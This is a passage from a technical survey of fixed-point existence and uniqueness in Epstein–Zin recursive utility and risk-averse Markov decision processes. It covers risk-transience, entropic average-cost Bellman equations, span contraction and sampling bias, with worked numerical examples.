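Because Λ concerns the long run, it does not change if the agent in the two-regime model cannot observe the regime and has to infer it from past growth, even though the state space is then a continuum of beliefs. For the same reason, if the agent chooses consumption in an economy with growing technology, technology alone determines Λ as long as consumption stays within fixed multiples of technology.

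### Unbounded states

If the state is unbounded, Borovička and Stachurski still prove that a solution exists exactly when Λ < 1, provided that K is continuous and some power of K satisfies a compactness condition. They do not prove that the solution is unique. O'Neil works with functions that have a finite second moment and verifies a condition of this kind for the Bansal–Yaron model with constant volatility. At γ = 10, β = 0.998 and ψ = 1.5, Λ is about 0.998, so a solution exists. O'Neil calls this solution unique, but the theorem does not establish that.

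The continuity condition fails in the model by Schorfheide, Song and Yaron, whose lognormal volatility ruled out an integrable solution at unit elasticity. At ψ = 1.97 and γ = 8.89, the expected value of (C₁/C₀)^(1−γ) is infinite without truncation, so G and Λ are both zero. K then maps a constant function to one with an infinite mean, so the theorem does not apply. Borovička and Stachurski simulate the model at these values and estimate Λ at about 0.9994, but their estimate describes a truncated model, because no feasible number of simulated paths includes the rare volatility shocks that make the expectation infinite.

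### Conditions on growth over one period

Montrucchio and Stanca avoid the compactness conditions by testing growth one period at a time. Let h = R(C′)/C be the certainty equivalent of next period's consumption relative to current consumption. Their main conditions are:

| | ψ below 1 | ψ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A utility exists if | h exceeds β^(1/\|r\|) by a fixed margin in every state | h is below β^(−1/r) by a fixed margin in every state |
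| No utility exists if | h is at most β^(1/\|r\|) in every state | h is at least β^(−1/r) in every state |

Risk-adjusted growth must not be too slow when the elasticity is low, or too fast when it is high, as in the case without uncertainty. These conditions apply to many certainty equivalents besides the power mean and allow unbounded consumption. The conditions don't determine whether a utility exists when h is above the limit in some states and below it in others.

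Epstein–Zin utility is unique among utilities that stay between two fixed positive multiples of consumption. Montrucchio and Stanca use the lower-perimeter test to prove this for order-concave certainty equivalents, meaning those that are concave along any pair of processes where one is never below the other. The power mean has this property for every γ ≥ 0. When ψ is above 1, they also require h to stay above some positive number.

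A scaling argument shows that any two comparable utilities U and V must be equal, at least when R is positively homogeneous. Let λ be the largest number for which U ≥ λV at every date and in every state, and suppose λ < 1. Then R(U′) ≥ λR(V′), so U is at least the value the recursion gives for current consumption C and λR(V′). Replacing C with λC would give exactly λV, so using C itself gives more than λV. Because V stays within fixed multiples of consumption, the excess is at least a fixed percentage of λV. So U ≥ λ′V for some λ′ > λ, which contradicts the choice of λ. Therefore U ≥ V, and swapping the two gives U = V. This argument needs neither order concavity nor a positive lower bound on h.

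### The Mehra–Prescott economy

In a 1985 model by Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, consumption either grows by 5.4 per cent in a year or shrinks by 1.6 per cent, and each state has a 43 per cent chance of repeating. Montrucchio and Stanca use Philippe Weil's calibration with β = 0.95. They consider every elasticity of at least 0.1 and every positive risk aversion up to 10, excluding 1 in both cases. Throughout this range, h lies between 1.008 and 1.024, while its lower limit is never above 0.9943 and its upper limit is always above 1.053. There is therefore exactly one comparable utility for every combination of parameters. For ψ = ½ and γ = 10, that utility is 1.263 times consumption after a good year and 1.273 times after a bad one. The ratio is slightly higher after a bad year because the economy is more likely to switch states than to stay in the same one.

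Utility fails to exist only if growth is quite different. With γ = 10, raising both growth factors by 5 per cent increases h to at least 1.059, and no utility exists if r is 0.8964 or more. Lowering both by 3 per cent reduces h to at most 0.9874, and no utility exists if r is −4.041 or less. These changes are economically large, because they move average growth from 1.9 per cent a year to 7.0 and −1.2 per cent respectively.

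The exact test locates the boundary between the two conditions on h. The original matrix K has a spectral radius of about 0.880 at γ = 10, which gives G ≈ 1.014 before the change in growth. In terms of the elasticity, the results are:

| Change in both growth factors | Condition on h guarantees one utility | Exact boundary, Λ = 1 | Condition on h rules out any utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | ψ below 4.36 | ψ = 5.37 | ψ at least 9.65 |
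| −3% | ψ above 0.300 | ψ = 0.240 | ψ at most 0.198 |

The one-period conditions leave a wide gap in the first row because they use only the best and worst states. However, they also apply to preferences for which no matrix K is available.

### Hidden regimes and ambiguity

Nengjiu Ju and Jianjun Miao's model uses one such preference, smooth ambiguity. Mean log growth is 2.3 per cent in a good regime and −6.8 per cent in a bad one, and the agent infers the regime from past growth. The agent computes a certainty equivalent for each regime, then combines the two using a separate degree of aversion to uncertainty about the regime. Earlier work had established existence for this model when the elasticity differs from 1, but not uniqueness.

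Montrucchio and Stanca prove uniqueness among comparable utilities for Ju and Miao's calibration, where ψ = 1.5. The agent's belief stays between 0.484 and 0.978, so h is bounded even though consumption growth is not. The maximum of h is 1.019, well below the limit of 1.079.

They also settle the case of multiple priors, in which the agent evaluates the future under the worse regime and h is 0.934 in every state. Under robust-control preferences with unit elasticity, h lies between 0.968 and 1.019, which again guarantees a unique comparable utility. Christensen had already proved uniqueness for this case in a class of thin-tailed functions.

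Greater aversion to ambiguity lowers risk-adjusted growth, which at this elasticity makes it harder for utility to fail to exist. Under multiple priors, growth factors must rise by about 15.5 per cent before utility ceases to exist. Under smooth ambiguity, a rise of 8.3 per cent is enough if the chance of staying in the bad regime also falls from 0.516 to 0.200.

### Many solutions without any uncertainty

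The restriction to comparable utilities is necessary even when consumption equals 1 forever. The recursion is then

Vₜ = [ (1 − β) + βVₜ₊₁^r ]^(1/r).

The constant V = 1 solves it. Montrucchio and Stanca point out that Vₜ = (1 + Aβ^(−t))^(1/r) also solves it for every A ≥ 0, because the factor β cancels one power of 1/β. With β = 0.95 and A = 0.01, the values are:

| Period | ψ = 2 | ψ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
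| 0 | 1.02 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.885 |
| 100 | 7.23 | 0.372 |
| 200 | about 82,000 | 0.0035 |

Consumption does not change in any of these periods, so when A ≠ 0, utility is high or low today only because it will be even higher or lower tomorrow. Only A = 0 keeps utility within fixed multiples of consumption.

A 1 per cent rise in current consumption C raises V by about (1 − β)(C/V)^r per cent. This effect stays above a positive bound if V is comparable with consumption, but it tends to zero along every solution with A > 0, so the scaling argument does not rule out these solutions.

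### Why unit elasticity is different

When ψ = 1, r is zero and the effect of current consumption is 1 − β at every level of utility. The scaling argument then rules out a second solution only if it is comparable with the first.

At other elasticities, current consumption also bounds utility directly. If ψ is above 1, V is at least (1 − β)^(1/r) times C, because the future can only add to this amount. If ψ is below 1, the same expression is an upper bound. Neither bound holds at ψ = 1, where utility can be any positive multiple of consumption.

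Montrucchio and Stanca call a utility separable if it equals consumption times a function of the current state. At unit elasticity, they find two separable utilities in each of two calibrated models. In the table, H is the rate of disasters and X is the persistent part of expected growth:

| Model | Higher utility, V/C | Lower utility, V/C | Lower as a share of higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disasters | exp(0.37 − 83.4H) | exp(−3.02 − 278H) | 2.3% at the mean of H |
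| Bansal–Yaron, constant volatility | exp(0.11 + 43.5X) | exp(−1.22 − 46.5X − 20,510X²) | 26% at X = 0 |

In the disaster model, these are the two affine solutions of Christensen's entropic equation. Utility scales one for one with consumption, so moving from the higher to the lower utility is equivalent to permanently losing about 98 per cent of consumption. None of the four utilities is comparable with consumption, and no comparable utility exists in either model at ψ = 1, because h approaches zero as disaster risk rises in the disaster model and is unbounded in the Bansal–Yaron model.

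The recursion also has solutions that depend on the date. If V solves it at ψ = 1, so does λ^(β^(−t)) Vₜ for every λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.99 and β = 0.95, this solution is 1 per cent lower than V at the start and 82 per cent lower after 100 periods.

Changing the elasticity in the disaster model from 1 to 1.9 restores uniqueness. The largest value of h is 1.00146, just below the limit of 1.00169, so a utility comparable with consumption exists. Montrucchio and Stanca prove that only one such utility is separable. Their lower-perimeter test leaves open whether a non-separable one exists, but the scaling argument rules it out. The lower bound on utility is only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ times consumption, but it excludes any utility that falls to zero relative to consumption as disaster risk rises.

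### Does the class select the right utility or assume it?

Uniqueness among comparable utilities is useful only if there is a reason to restrict attention to them, and finite horizons provide one. Suppose the agent's life ends after n periods and final utility is a fixed multiple of consumption. Montrucchio and Stanca prove that, under their conditions for uniqueness, utility converges to the comparable solution as n grows, whatever the multiple. The solutions with A > 0 in the constant-consumption example require a final utility that grows or shrinks exponentially relative to consumption, so it is reasonable to exclude them if an infinite horizon is treated as the limit of long finite ones.

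Separability is harder to defend as a selection rule. Montrucchio and Stanca call it "a natural selection criterion" at elasticities other than 1. It rules out utilities that depend on the date or on irrelevant history, which is sensible when the state contains everything that affects future consumption. But selecting by separability assumes the property that the unwanted solutions lack, and it still leaves two candidates at unit elasticity.

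In both models, iteration starting from consumption itself converges to the higher utility, which is another reason to choose it. In the disaster model, the utilities at nearby elasticities also favour it. For any fixed guess, the recursion returns a higher value when ψ is above 1 than when ψ = 1, because power means rise with their exponent. The unique comparable utility for ψ slightly above 1 is therefore at least as large as the higher utility at ψ = 1, so it cannot approach the lower one as ψ falls to 1. Choosing the lower utility would imply a sudden loss of almost all welfare when ψ falls from just above 1 to 1, a negligible change in preferences.

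The recursion alone does not rule out the lower utility. Montrucchio and Stanca compare the multiple solutions to those in monetary models where a weak policy response allows several self-fulfilling paths for inflation. Similarly, pessimism about utility in distant states can justify pessimism today. But utility is meant to rank consumption streams, which makes sense only if the same rule picks the solution for every stream. Taking the limit of finite-horizon solutions provides such a rule.

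A class can also be too small to contain any solution. In the widely used Bansal–Yaron model with ψ = 1.5, the test value Λ shows that a utility exists, but h is unbounded, so the class of utilities comparable with consumption contains no solution. It is an open question whether the model has more than one utility at elasticities other than 1.

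## What happens without discounting?

Without discounting (β = 1), adding a constant k to a guess v raises T v by k. The operator leaves the distance between v and v + k unchanged, so it can't be a contraction in the supremum norm. An endless process may also have an infinite total cost. We can still get a finite answer by studying processes that eventually stop, or by dividing the total cost by the number of periods.

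### Total cost until termination

Consider a process that costs 1 per period. After each period it continues with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops, after which it costs nothing. Fixing the value at 0 after stopping removes the free constant, and the Bellman equation is

V = 1 + ρ(V with probability 0.9, otherwise 0).

For a coherent functional, positive homogeneity turns the last term into qV, where q is the functional's value for a cost of 1 incurred only if the process continues. If q < 1, the only solution is V = 1/(1 − q). For expected shortfall (ES) at level ℓ, q is the largest continuation probability allowed in the dual form, which is the smaller of 0.9/(1 − ℓ) and 1. At level 0.1, q = 1, so the process continues forever in the worst case and the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which has no solution.

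For entropic risk with θ > 0, substituting y = exp(θV) makes the equation linear:

y = e^θ (0.1 + 0.9y), so y = 0.1e^θ / (1 − 0.9e^θ).

This gives a finite V only if 0.9e^θ < 1, so θ must be below −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. Above that value, the formula gives a negative y (about −1.23 at θ = 0.2), which has no real logarithm.

| Functional, applied at every step | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Expectation | 10 |
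| Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 | 13.4 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Entropic risk, θ ≥ 0.105 | infinite |
| ES at level 0.05 | 19 |
| Entropic value-at-risk at level 0.05 | 50 |
| ES or entropic value-at-risk at level 0.1 or above | infinite |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | 100 |

The discounted linear–quadratic system also had a limit on θ, but its costs and noise were unbounded. Here the cost per period is at most 1 and only the duration is unbounded. With several non-terminal states and a cost of 1 in each, the critical value of θ is −log Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between those states. The same eigenvalue can also measure safety. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) explains that the eigenvalue's logarithm is the long-run growth rate of the probability that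 a process has never left a given safe set. This rate is negative if the process eventually leaves.

A cautious agent who collects gains faces no such limit. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) gives an example in which a safe action yields a total of 6, while a risky one yields either 2 or an infinite total, with equal probability. The risky action has an infinite expectation, but its entropic certainty equivalent is 2 + (log 2)/θ, or 2.69 at θ = 1. The paper points out that the certainty equivalent is finite whenever a finite total has positive probability, so the agent can compare strategies that might earn an infinite total.

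### Risk-transience

A process is transient if it is certain to stop and its expected duration is finite. The one-state example shows that this isn't enough to keep a nested risk evaluation finite. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) gives a similar example with a continuation probability of one half, where nested ES is infinite at levels of 0.5 and above. The paper replaces transience with a condition that also covers the distributions available to the adversary.

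Fix a policy and a coherent one-step functional. In each state, let the adversary pick a distribution from the set in the dual form. Together these choices give a transition matrix, and deleting the row and column of the absorbing state leaves a matrix M. Let A_j be any product of j such matrices, which may differ from one another. The model is risk-transient under the policy if there are a weight function w ≥ 1 and a constant K such that

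‖A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T‖_w ≤ K for every T and every choice of the A_j.

With w = 1, this means the expected number of further periods before absorption is at most K whatever the adversary does. In the one-state example with ES at level 0.05, q ≈ 0.947, so the sum is at most q/(1 − q) = 18. At level 0.1, the adversary can choose M = 1, and the sum grows without limit.

If the same K works for every policy, the model is uniformly risk-transient. For such models, Çavuş and Ruszczyński prove that a function with finite weighted norm that is zero in the absorbing state solves the Bellman equation if and only if it is the optimal nested cost. They assume compact action sets and suitable continuity, and costs may be positive or negative but must grow no faster than w. A policy that picks a minimising action in every state is then optimal among stationary deterministic policies. If costs are also bounded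 below and a measurability condition holds, the policy is also optimal among deterministic policies that change over time.

The proof of uniqueness for a fixed policy starts with any solution v and applies the equation T times. This shows that v differs from the nested cost of the first T periods by at most A_T|v|, the worst-case expected size of v at the state reached after T periods. Since the sums of the A_j are bounded, A_T shrinks to zero as T grows, so v must equal the nested cost over the infinite horizon.

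When the number of states is finite, the operator is also a contraction in a suitable norm. Let τ(s) be the longest expected time to absorption from state s under any combination of policy and adversary. If two guesses are both zero in the absorbing state and differ by at most dτ elsewhere, then by the triangle inequality for coherent functionals their evaluations differ by at most dρ(τ), which is at most d(τ − 1). The operator therefore contracts by a factor of 1 − 1/τ_max in the norm weighted by τ, where τ_max is the largest value of τ. In the example with ES at level 0.05, τ is 19 and the factor is 0.947.

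Çavuş and Ruszczyński also solve a selling problem in which the seller can pay c₀ to wait for another offer S and can still accept earlier offers. The seller should accept any offer of at least x*, where

min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[max(S − x*, 0)] = c₀.

If offers are uniform between 0 and 100 and waiting costs 2, a risk-neutral seller accepts any offer above 80. Under ES at level 0.5, the adversary restricts offers to between 0 and 50, and the seller accepts any offer above about 36.

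### Is it enough that the goal can be reached?

In *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021) study an agent, such as a planetary rover, that must reach a goal at the lowest nested cost. They assume only that, under every policy, the agent has a positive probability of reaching the goal within some fixed number of steps. From this they conclude that the nested cost is finite for every coherent functional and that the Bellman equation has a unique solution.

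The one-state example contradicts this conclusion. The goal can be reached in one step, but nested ES is infinite from level 0.1 upwards. Even at level 0.05, where the total is finite, the claimed upper bound is 10 and the correct value is 19. The proof mistakenly bounds the cost of late periods using the original probability of not having reached the goal. It omits the factor by which the adversary can raise that probability, which under ES can be as large as 1/(1 − ℓ) at every step.

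The conclusion does hold for finite models if the adversary can't remove any transition. The mean plus λ times the upper semideviation meets this condition for λ between 0 and 1, so reachability is enough. ES and entropic value-at-risk, which Ahmadi and colleagues use in their experiments, require a separate check for risk-transience.

Applying the functional once to the total cost gives different results from nesting it. In the one-state example, static ES at level 0.1 is only 11, because it averages the worst 90 per cent of runs, which are those that last at least two periods. For entropic risk, however, the nested and static equations coincide when β = 1, as *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) notes, so the best policy need not change with the date.

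*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) proves that a stationary policy is optimal for the static criterion in transient models under both entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk, with rewards of either sign. The result for entropic value-at-risk follows from the result for entropic risk. Entropic value-at-risk is the minimum over t of entropic risk with parameter t plus a term that does not depend on the policy, so we can minimise over policies before minimising over t. At level 0.95 the minimum in the one-state example is about 55, at t ≈ 0.087, whereas the nested version is infinite. Su and colleagues suggest that total reward may be a better criterion than discounted reward for many risk-averse learning problems, because discounted versions usually require history-dependent policies. Simpler policies are a good argument for total reward,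 but the entropic total cost is still finite only if θ is below its critical value.

### When randomising helps

A risk-neutral agent never gains by choosing actions at random, because the expected cost of a mixture is the average of the expected costs. Çavuş and Ruszczyński show that a risk-averse agent sometimes can. In their example, a patient decides each month whether to wait or to have an organ transplant. Each month of waiting counts as a month of life and carries a 0.118 per cent chance of death. The transplant has a 9.2 per cent chance of death. (The transition probabilities are illustrative, not medical data.)

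In expectation, never having the transplant gives 847 months of life, compared with 554 for an immediate transplant. Under the mean–semideviation functional with λ = 1, the certainty equivalents are much closer:

| Policy | Certainty equivalent, months |
|---|---|
| Never have the transplant | 424.0 |
| Have it at once | 424.7 |
| Have it each month with probability 1.27% | 427.6 |

The random policy spreads the danger of surgery over a long wait, so that no single month carries much of it.

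This advantage depends on how the agent evaluates its own randomisation. Çavuş and Ruszczyński apply the functional to the action and the next state together. If the agent instead averages the evaluations of the separate actions, as Shen and colleagues do, randomising can't help. The advantage also requires the patient to follow the result of the draw. If the draw selects surgery, that option is worth 424.7 months, but ignoring the result and drawing again next month would be worth 427.6.

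Deterministic policies are sufficient for ES, even with joint evaluation. ES is a minimum over expressions that are linear in the probabilities, so it is concave in the mixture. A concave function on an interval is lowest at an endpoint. Deterministic policies are also sufficient for entropic risk, since exp(θ × risk) is linear in the probabilities.

### The multiplicative Bellman equation

For a process that never stops, the natural criterion is the long-run average cost. With entropic risk, it is the limit of

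(1/(θn)) log E[exp(θ(c₀ + … + c_{n−1}))]

as n grows. Suppose the lowest n-period cost from state s is approximately nγ + h(s), where γ is the average and h measures how much worse it is to start in one state than in another. One more period adds γ, which suggests the equation γ + h = T h. Multiplying by θ > 0 and exponentiating gives the multiplicative Bellman equation:

e^(θ(γ + h(s))) = min over a of e^(θc(s, a)) E[e^(θh(s′))].

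Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this approach in 1972 for models with finitely many states and actions.

If h is a bounded solution, so is h + k for every constant k, so the value function is unique at best up to an added constant. But every bounded solution has the same γ. Applying T repeatedly to γ + h = T h gives Tⁿh = nγ + h. Since T never increases distances, Tⁿ0 is within ‖h‖ of Tⁿh and therefore within 2‖h‖ of nγ. Dividing by n and letting n grow shows that γ is the average cost from every starting state. This argument works for every monotone and translation-invariant functional.

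For a fixed policy, the equation is an eigenvalue problem. Let B be the matrix with entries e^(θc(s)) P(s, s′), where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and write y = e^(θh). Then

e^(θγ) y = B y.

If the chain is irreducible (every state can eventually be reached from every other), the Perron–Frobenius theorem applies. B then has a positive eigenvector, which is unique up to a positive factor, and its eigenvalue is the spectral radius of B. The average cost is therefore γ = log(spectral radius of B)/θ, and multiplying y by a positive factor adds a constant to h.

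For example, suppose there are two states, with costs 0 and 1, and the next state is equally likely to be either. At θ = 1, B has rows (½, ½) and (e/2, e/2). Its spectral radius is (1 + e)/2, which gives γ ≈ 0.62, compared with 0.5 for a risk-neutral agent. The eigenvector is (1, e), so starting in the costly state is worse by exactly 1.

### Why states must communicate

If a zero-cost absorbing state replaces termination in the first example, the process is certain to leave the costly state, after 10 periods on average. The risk-neutral average cost is therefore 0 from both states, and the risk-neutral equation has the solution γ = 0, with h = 10 in the costly state and h = 0 in the absorbing state.

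With entropic risk, the small chance of a very long stay can dominate. The process remains in the costly state for n periods with probability 0.9ⁿ, and such a run contributes (0.9e^θ)ⁿ to the expected exponential. If 0.9e^θ > 1, the average cost from the costly state is

1 + (log 0.9)/θ,

which is about 0.89 at θ = 1. The average from the free state is still 0. Since a bounded solution would imply the same average from both states, no single constant solves the equation.

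Arapostathis and Borkar (2021), in *Linear and Dynamic Programs for Risk-Sensitive Cost Minimization*, describe the average cost using an adversary who chooses the transitions and incurs a relative-entropy penalty. In this chain, at θ = 1, the penalty for keeping the process in the costly state is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 per period. Subtracting it from the cost of 1 leaves 0.89. In the general problem, only the adversary controls the transitions, while the agent's actions affect the payoff. Arapostathis and Borkar use this structure to calculate the averages by linear programming, even when the states do not communicate.

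The critical value of θ, −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105, is the same for the average cost as for the total cost. Below it, the average is 0 and h is the total cost until absorption, for example 13.4 at θ = 0.05. At the critical value, the average is 0 from both states, but the equation has no solution because h would have to be infinite. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005), in *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost*, prove both facts for a chain with one more costly state. A constant average is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a solution.

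They also show what replaces the constant. If γ(s) is the lowest average cost from state s, then

γ(s) = min over a of max{ γ(s′) : s′ can follow s under a }.

The risk-neutral counterpart replaces the maximum with the expectation of γ(s′). Suppose an action leads with probability one in a million to a state whose average is 1, and otherwise to one whose average is 0. The risk-neutral average is one millionth, but the entropic average is 1 for every θ > 0, because dividing by n removes the effect of any fixed positive probability.

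Adding a small chance of returning from the free state to the costly one makes the chain irreducible and restores a solution. At θ = 1, the results are:

| Chance of returning | Average, risk-neutral | Average, entropic | Difference in h, risk-neutral | Difference in h, entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.902 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.895 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00001 | 0.895 | 10 | 14.2 |
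| 0 | 0 | 0.895 or 0 | 10 | no solution |

As the chance of returning approaches zero, the risk-neutral solution approaches that of the absorbing chain, but the entropic difference grows without limit. The entropic average from the free state also jumps from 0.895 to 0 when returning becomes impossible, so rounding a tiny return probability to zero greatly changes the answer.

### Conditions that restore a solution

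Howard and Matheson assumed that all states communicate under every stationary policy and that the chain is aperiodic, meaning that it does not cycle through groups of states in a fixed order. In finite models, these assumptions guarantee a solution for every θ > 0.

The simultaneous Doeblin condition is weaker. It requires a single state that the process reaches within an expected time of at most M, from every starting state and under every stationary policy. In the risk-neutral case, this is enough for a constant average. With entropic risk, Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández report that it guarantees a solution only for sufficiently small θ. The absorbing chain satisfies the condition with M = 10, and for that chain θ must be below 0.105.

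Lyapunov conditions give an explicit limit on θ. *Risk-sensitive control of continuous time Markov chains* (2014) assumes that every stationary policy makes the chain irreducible and that some function e^V falls on average at a relative rate of at least δ outside a reference state. The time τ₀ to reach that state from state s then satisfies E[exp(ητ₀)] ≤ e^(V(s)) for every η < δ. Under some further assumptions, an optimal policy exists if θ times the largest cost is below δ. In the discrete-time, one-state example, 0.105 corresponds to δ.

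According to *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007), when the state space is infinite, even an ergodic process, which settles into the same long-run behaviour from every start, can have an optimal entropic average that depends on the initial state. The paper restores a constant average either by restricting θ to small values or by adding a condition that keeps expected exponential costs finite. Shen and colleagues extend Lyapunov and Doeblin-type conditions to the average-cost equation for general monotone and translation-invariant functionals, including problems with unbounded costs.

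### Contraction in the span seminorm

Since h is determined only up to a constant, distances should ignore constants too. The span seminorm does this:

sp(v) = max over s of v(s) − min over s of v(s).

The span of v is zero exactly when v is constant. If T contracts the span of the difference between any two functions, value iteration converges to h up to a constant. Relative value iteration keeps the iterates bounded by subtracting the value at a reference state at each iteration.

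For a fixed policy whose transition probabilities are all positive, a theorem that Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1957 gives a contraction factor. Let R be the largest value of

P(s, i)P(t, j) / (P(s, j)P(t, i))

over all states s, t, i and j. The entropic operator then contracts the span by a factor of at most (√R − 1)/(√R + 1), for every θ and every cost function. In the chain above, this factor is 0.8 when the chance of returning is 0.1, but 0.979 when it is 0.001 and 0.9993 when it is 10⁻⁶. If some transitions are impossible, one application of T may not contract the span at all. In a chain that alternates between two states, for example, errors switch places each round without shrinking.

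The guaranteed factor can also be much larger than the actual one. When the chance of returning is 0.001 and θ = 1, the error near the solution is multiplied by about 0.41 each round, which is the ratio of the two eigenvalues of B.

Local estimates of this kind are central to *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (Anugu, Pang and Sassone, 2026). Earlier convergence proofs either used span contraction and assumed that the probability of staying in the current state is bounded away from zero across all states, or studied a transformed process. The new algorithms instead update a trial average γ along with the values. They add up the excess cost, c − γ per period, until the process returns to a reference state. If the exponential of this total is too high, they raise γ, and if it is too low, they lower γ.

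This turns the average-cost problem into a sequence of problems with termination, which brings back the critical value. With the free state as the reference and θ = 1, the total excess cost from the costly state is finite only if 0.9e^(1−γ) < 1, so the trial average γ must exceed 0.89464. When the chance of returning from the free state to the costly state is 0.001, the true average is 0.89472, so a trial value only slightly too low has no fixed point.

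Anugu and colleagues therefore prove that their operators contract on bounded sets of functions, in a weighted supremum norm, and that the iterates stay where fixed points exist. If the chain is irreducible and recurrent under every stationary policy and the step sizes are in a suitable range, the values and the average converge geometrically. In their experiments on a queue with limited capacity, a version that uses each new value as soon as it is available worked particularly well for large risk parameters. Large steps sped up progress but did not guarantee convergence.

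### Several average costs on an unbounded state space

The proof that γ is unique assumed a bounded h. With an unbounded state space, the equation can have several solutions with different values of γ. Take the workload model of Al Ahdab and Leth, where each task costs 0.1 and generates half a new one on average, and suppose that a Poisson number of external tasks with mean one also arrives in each period. For θ = 1, trying h(x) = λx gives

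λ = 0.1 + (e^λ − 1)/2 and γ = e^λ − 1.

The equation for λ has the two solutions found earlier, 0.228 and 1.096. They imply average costs of 0.26 and 1.99, compared with 0.2 for a risk-neutral agent. Al Ahdab and Leth prove that the smallest fixed point gives the optimal average cost, so the correct answer is 0.26.

A condition called finite-step cost observability roughly requires every non-zero state to generate some cost within a fixed number of periods. When it holds, the fixed point is unique for risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents (θ ≤ 0), and the iteration converges to it geometrically. At θ = −1, for example, the workload model has only the solution λ ≈ 0.184, with an average cost of 0.17. For θ > 0, observability guarantees that the expected size of the state stays bounded over time under the optimal policy, but it does not rule out a second fixed point. The workload model satisfies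 the condition, since every task generates a cost immediately, but still has two solutions at θ = 1.

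## Does the fixed point survive approximation and learning from samples?

With bounded costs and β below 1, the exact Bellman operator for any monotone, translation-invariant risk functional is a contraction with factor β, so it has a unique fixed point. In practice, a solver stops after finitely many rounds, estimates the transition probabilities from data, and often stores the value function in compressed form. Sampling usually moves the fixed point but leaves it unique, while compression can create a second fixed point or leave none.

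### Faster ways to solve the exact equation

In *Semismooth Newton Methods for Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Gargiani, Micheli and colleagues (2025) rewrite the Bellman equation as v − T v = 0 and solve it with variants of Newton's method, which replaces a function with a simpler approximation at the current guess and solves that instead. They study finite problems with coherent functionals. For these, the approximation fixes the worst-case probabilities that the adversary in the dual form chooses for the current guess, which leaves a risk-neutral problem to solve.

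Their method I holds only the probabilities fixed, method II only the policy, and method III both. Method II turns out to be the risk-averse policy iteration that Ruszczyński proposed in 2010. They also study optimistic policy iteration, which applies T_π a set number of times instead of evaluating the policy fully. The times below are for random problems with 100 states and 5 actions, using expected shortfall (ES) at level 0.7:

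| Method | Work per round | Proven convergence | Seconds, β = 0.9 | Seconds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | apply T once | from any start | not reported | not reported |
| Optimistic policy iteration, 20 steps | apply T_π 20 times | from any start | 95.5 | 21.7 |
| Method I | solve a risk-neutral MDP | from any start | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Method II (policy iteration) | solve a nonlinear equation | from any start, if each solution is exact | 19.9 | 8.5 |
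| Method III | solve a linear system | near the solution only | 14.4 | 7.3 |

At β = 0.9, value iteration needed more than 150 rounds to reach a residual of 10⁻⁶, while method II needed fewer than 10. The Newton methods are fast because the ES operator is piecewise linear. Once a guess is close enough to V, the pieces that apply at the guess also apply at V, so the next round gives V exactly. In the two-state chain with ES at level 0.5, a first round with the original probabilities gives 8.18 for state 1, and a second round with the worst-case probabilities gives the exact value, 9. Value iteration took 66 rounds to get close to 9.

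The timings probably overstate the advantage, because Gargiani and colleagues solve a linear programme for every state and action each time they evaluate the operator. For ES, sorting the possible next values gives the same worst-case probabilities, so value iteration could need much less computation per round than in their implementation. They also report that method II oscillated when they set a strict tolerance for its inner loop, and they leave open whether method III converges from every starting point.

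### Why samples understate risk

Suppose an agent does not know the distribution of a cost X but has N independent samples of it. The obvious estimate of entropic risk is

(1/θ) log( (exp(θX₁) + … + exp(θX_N)) / N ).

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected logarithm of the average is at most the logarithm of the true expectation. The estimate is therefore too low on average for θ > 0 and too high for θ < 0, because dividing by a negative θ reverses the inequality. Both biases are towards the risk-neutral value. With a single sample, the estimate is X₁, whose average is the ordinary expectation. *Beyond Expectation* shows that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

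The bias can still be severe when the risk comes from rare events. Take a cost of 10 with probability 1 per cent and 0 otherwise, with θ = 1:

| Samples | Chance of seeing no loss | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 37% | 3.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5.34 |
| True value | | 5.40 |

ES has a bias in the same direction, because it is also concave in the probabilities.

Despite this bias, the fixed point is still unique if the agent estimates the transition probabilities once and then solves the estimated model. That model is itself an MDP, so its operator is a β-contraction with one bounded fixed point. If the one-step evaluations of the true V are wrong by at most ε, this fixed point is within βε/(1 − β) of V. At β = 0.99, a bias of 0.1 per step can become an error of 9.9.

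An agent that instead draws a new batch of samples for every update and averages the resulting estimates solves a different equation. Ruszczyński and Yang (2023) adopt that equation deliberately in *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning*. Their mini-batch functional is the expected value of ρ applied to a random batch of N outcomes, so the value of ρ on one batch is an unbiased estimate of the functional. The functional inherits monotonicity and translation invariance from ρ, so the contraction theorem applies to it.

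The drawback is that the agent's attitude to risk depends on the batch size. If ρ is the worst case, the mini-batch functional is the expected maximum of N draws. In the two-state chain, the value of state 1 is 8.18 for N = 1, 8.71 for N = 2 and 8.94 for N = 4, compared with 9 for the true worst case.

### How many samples entropic risk requires

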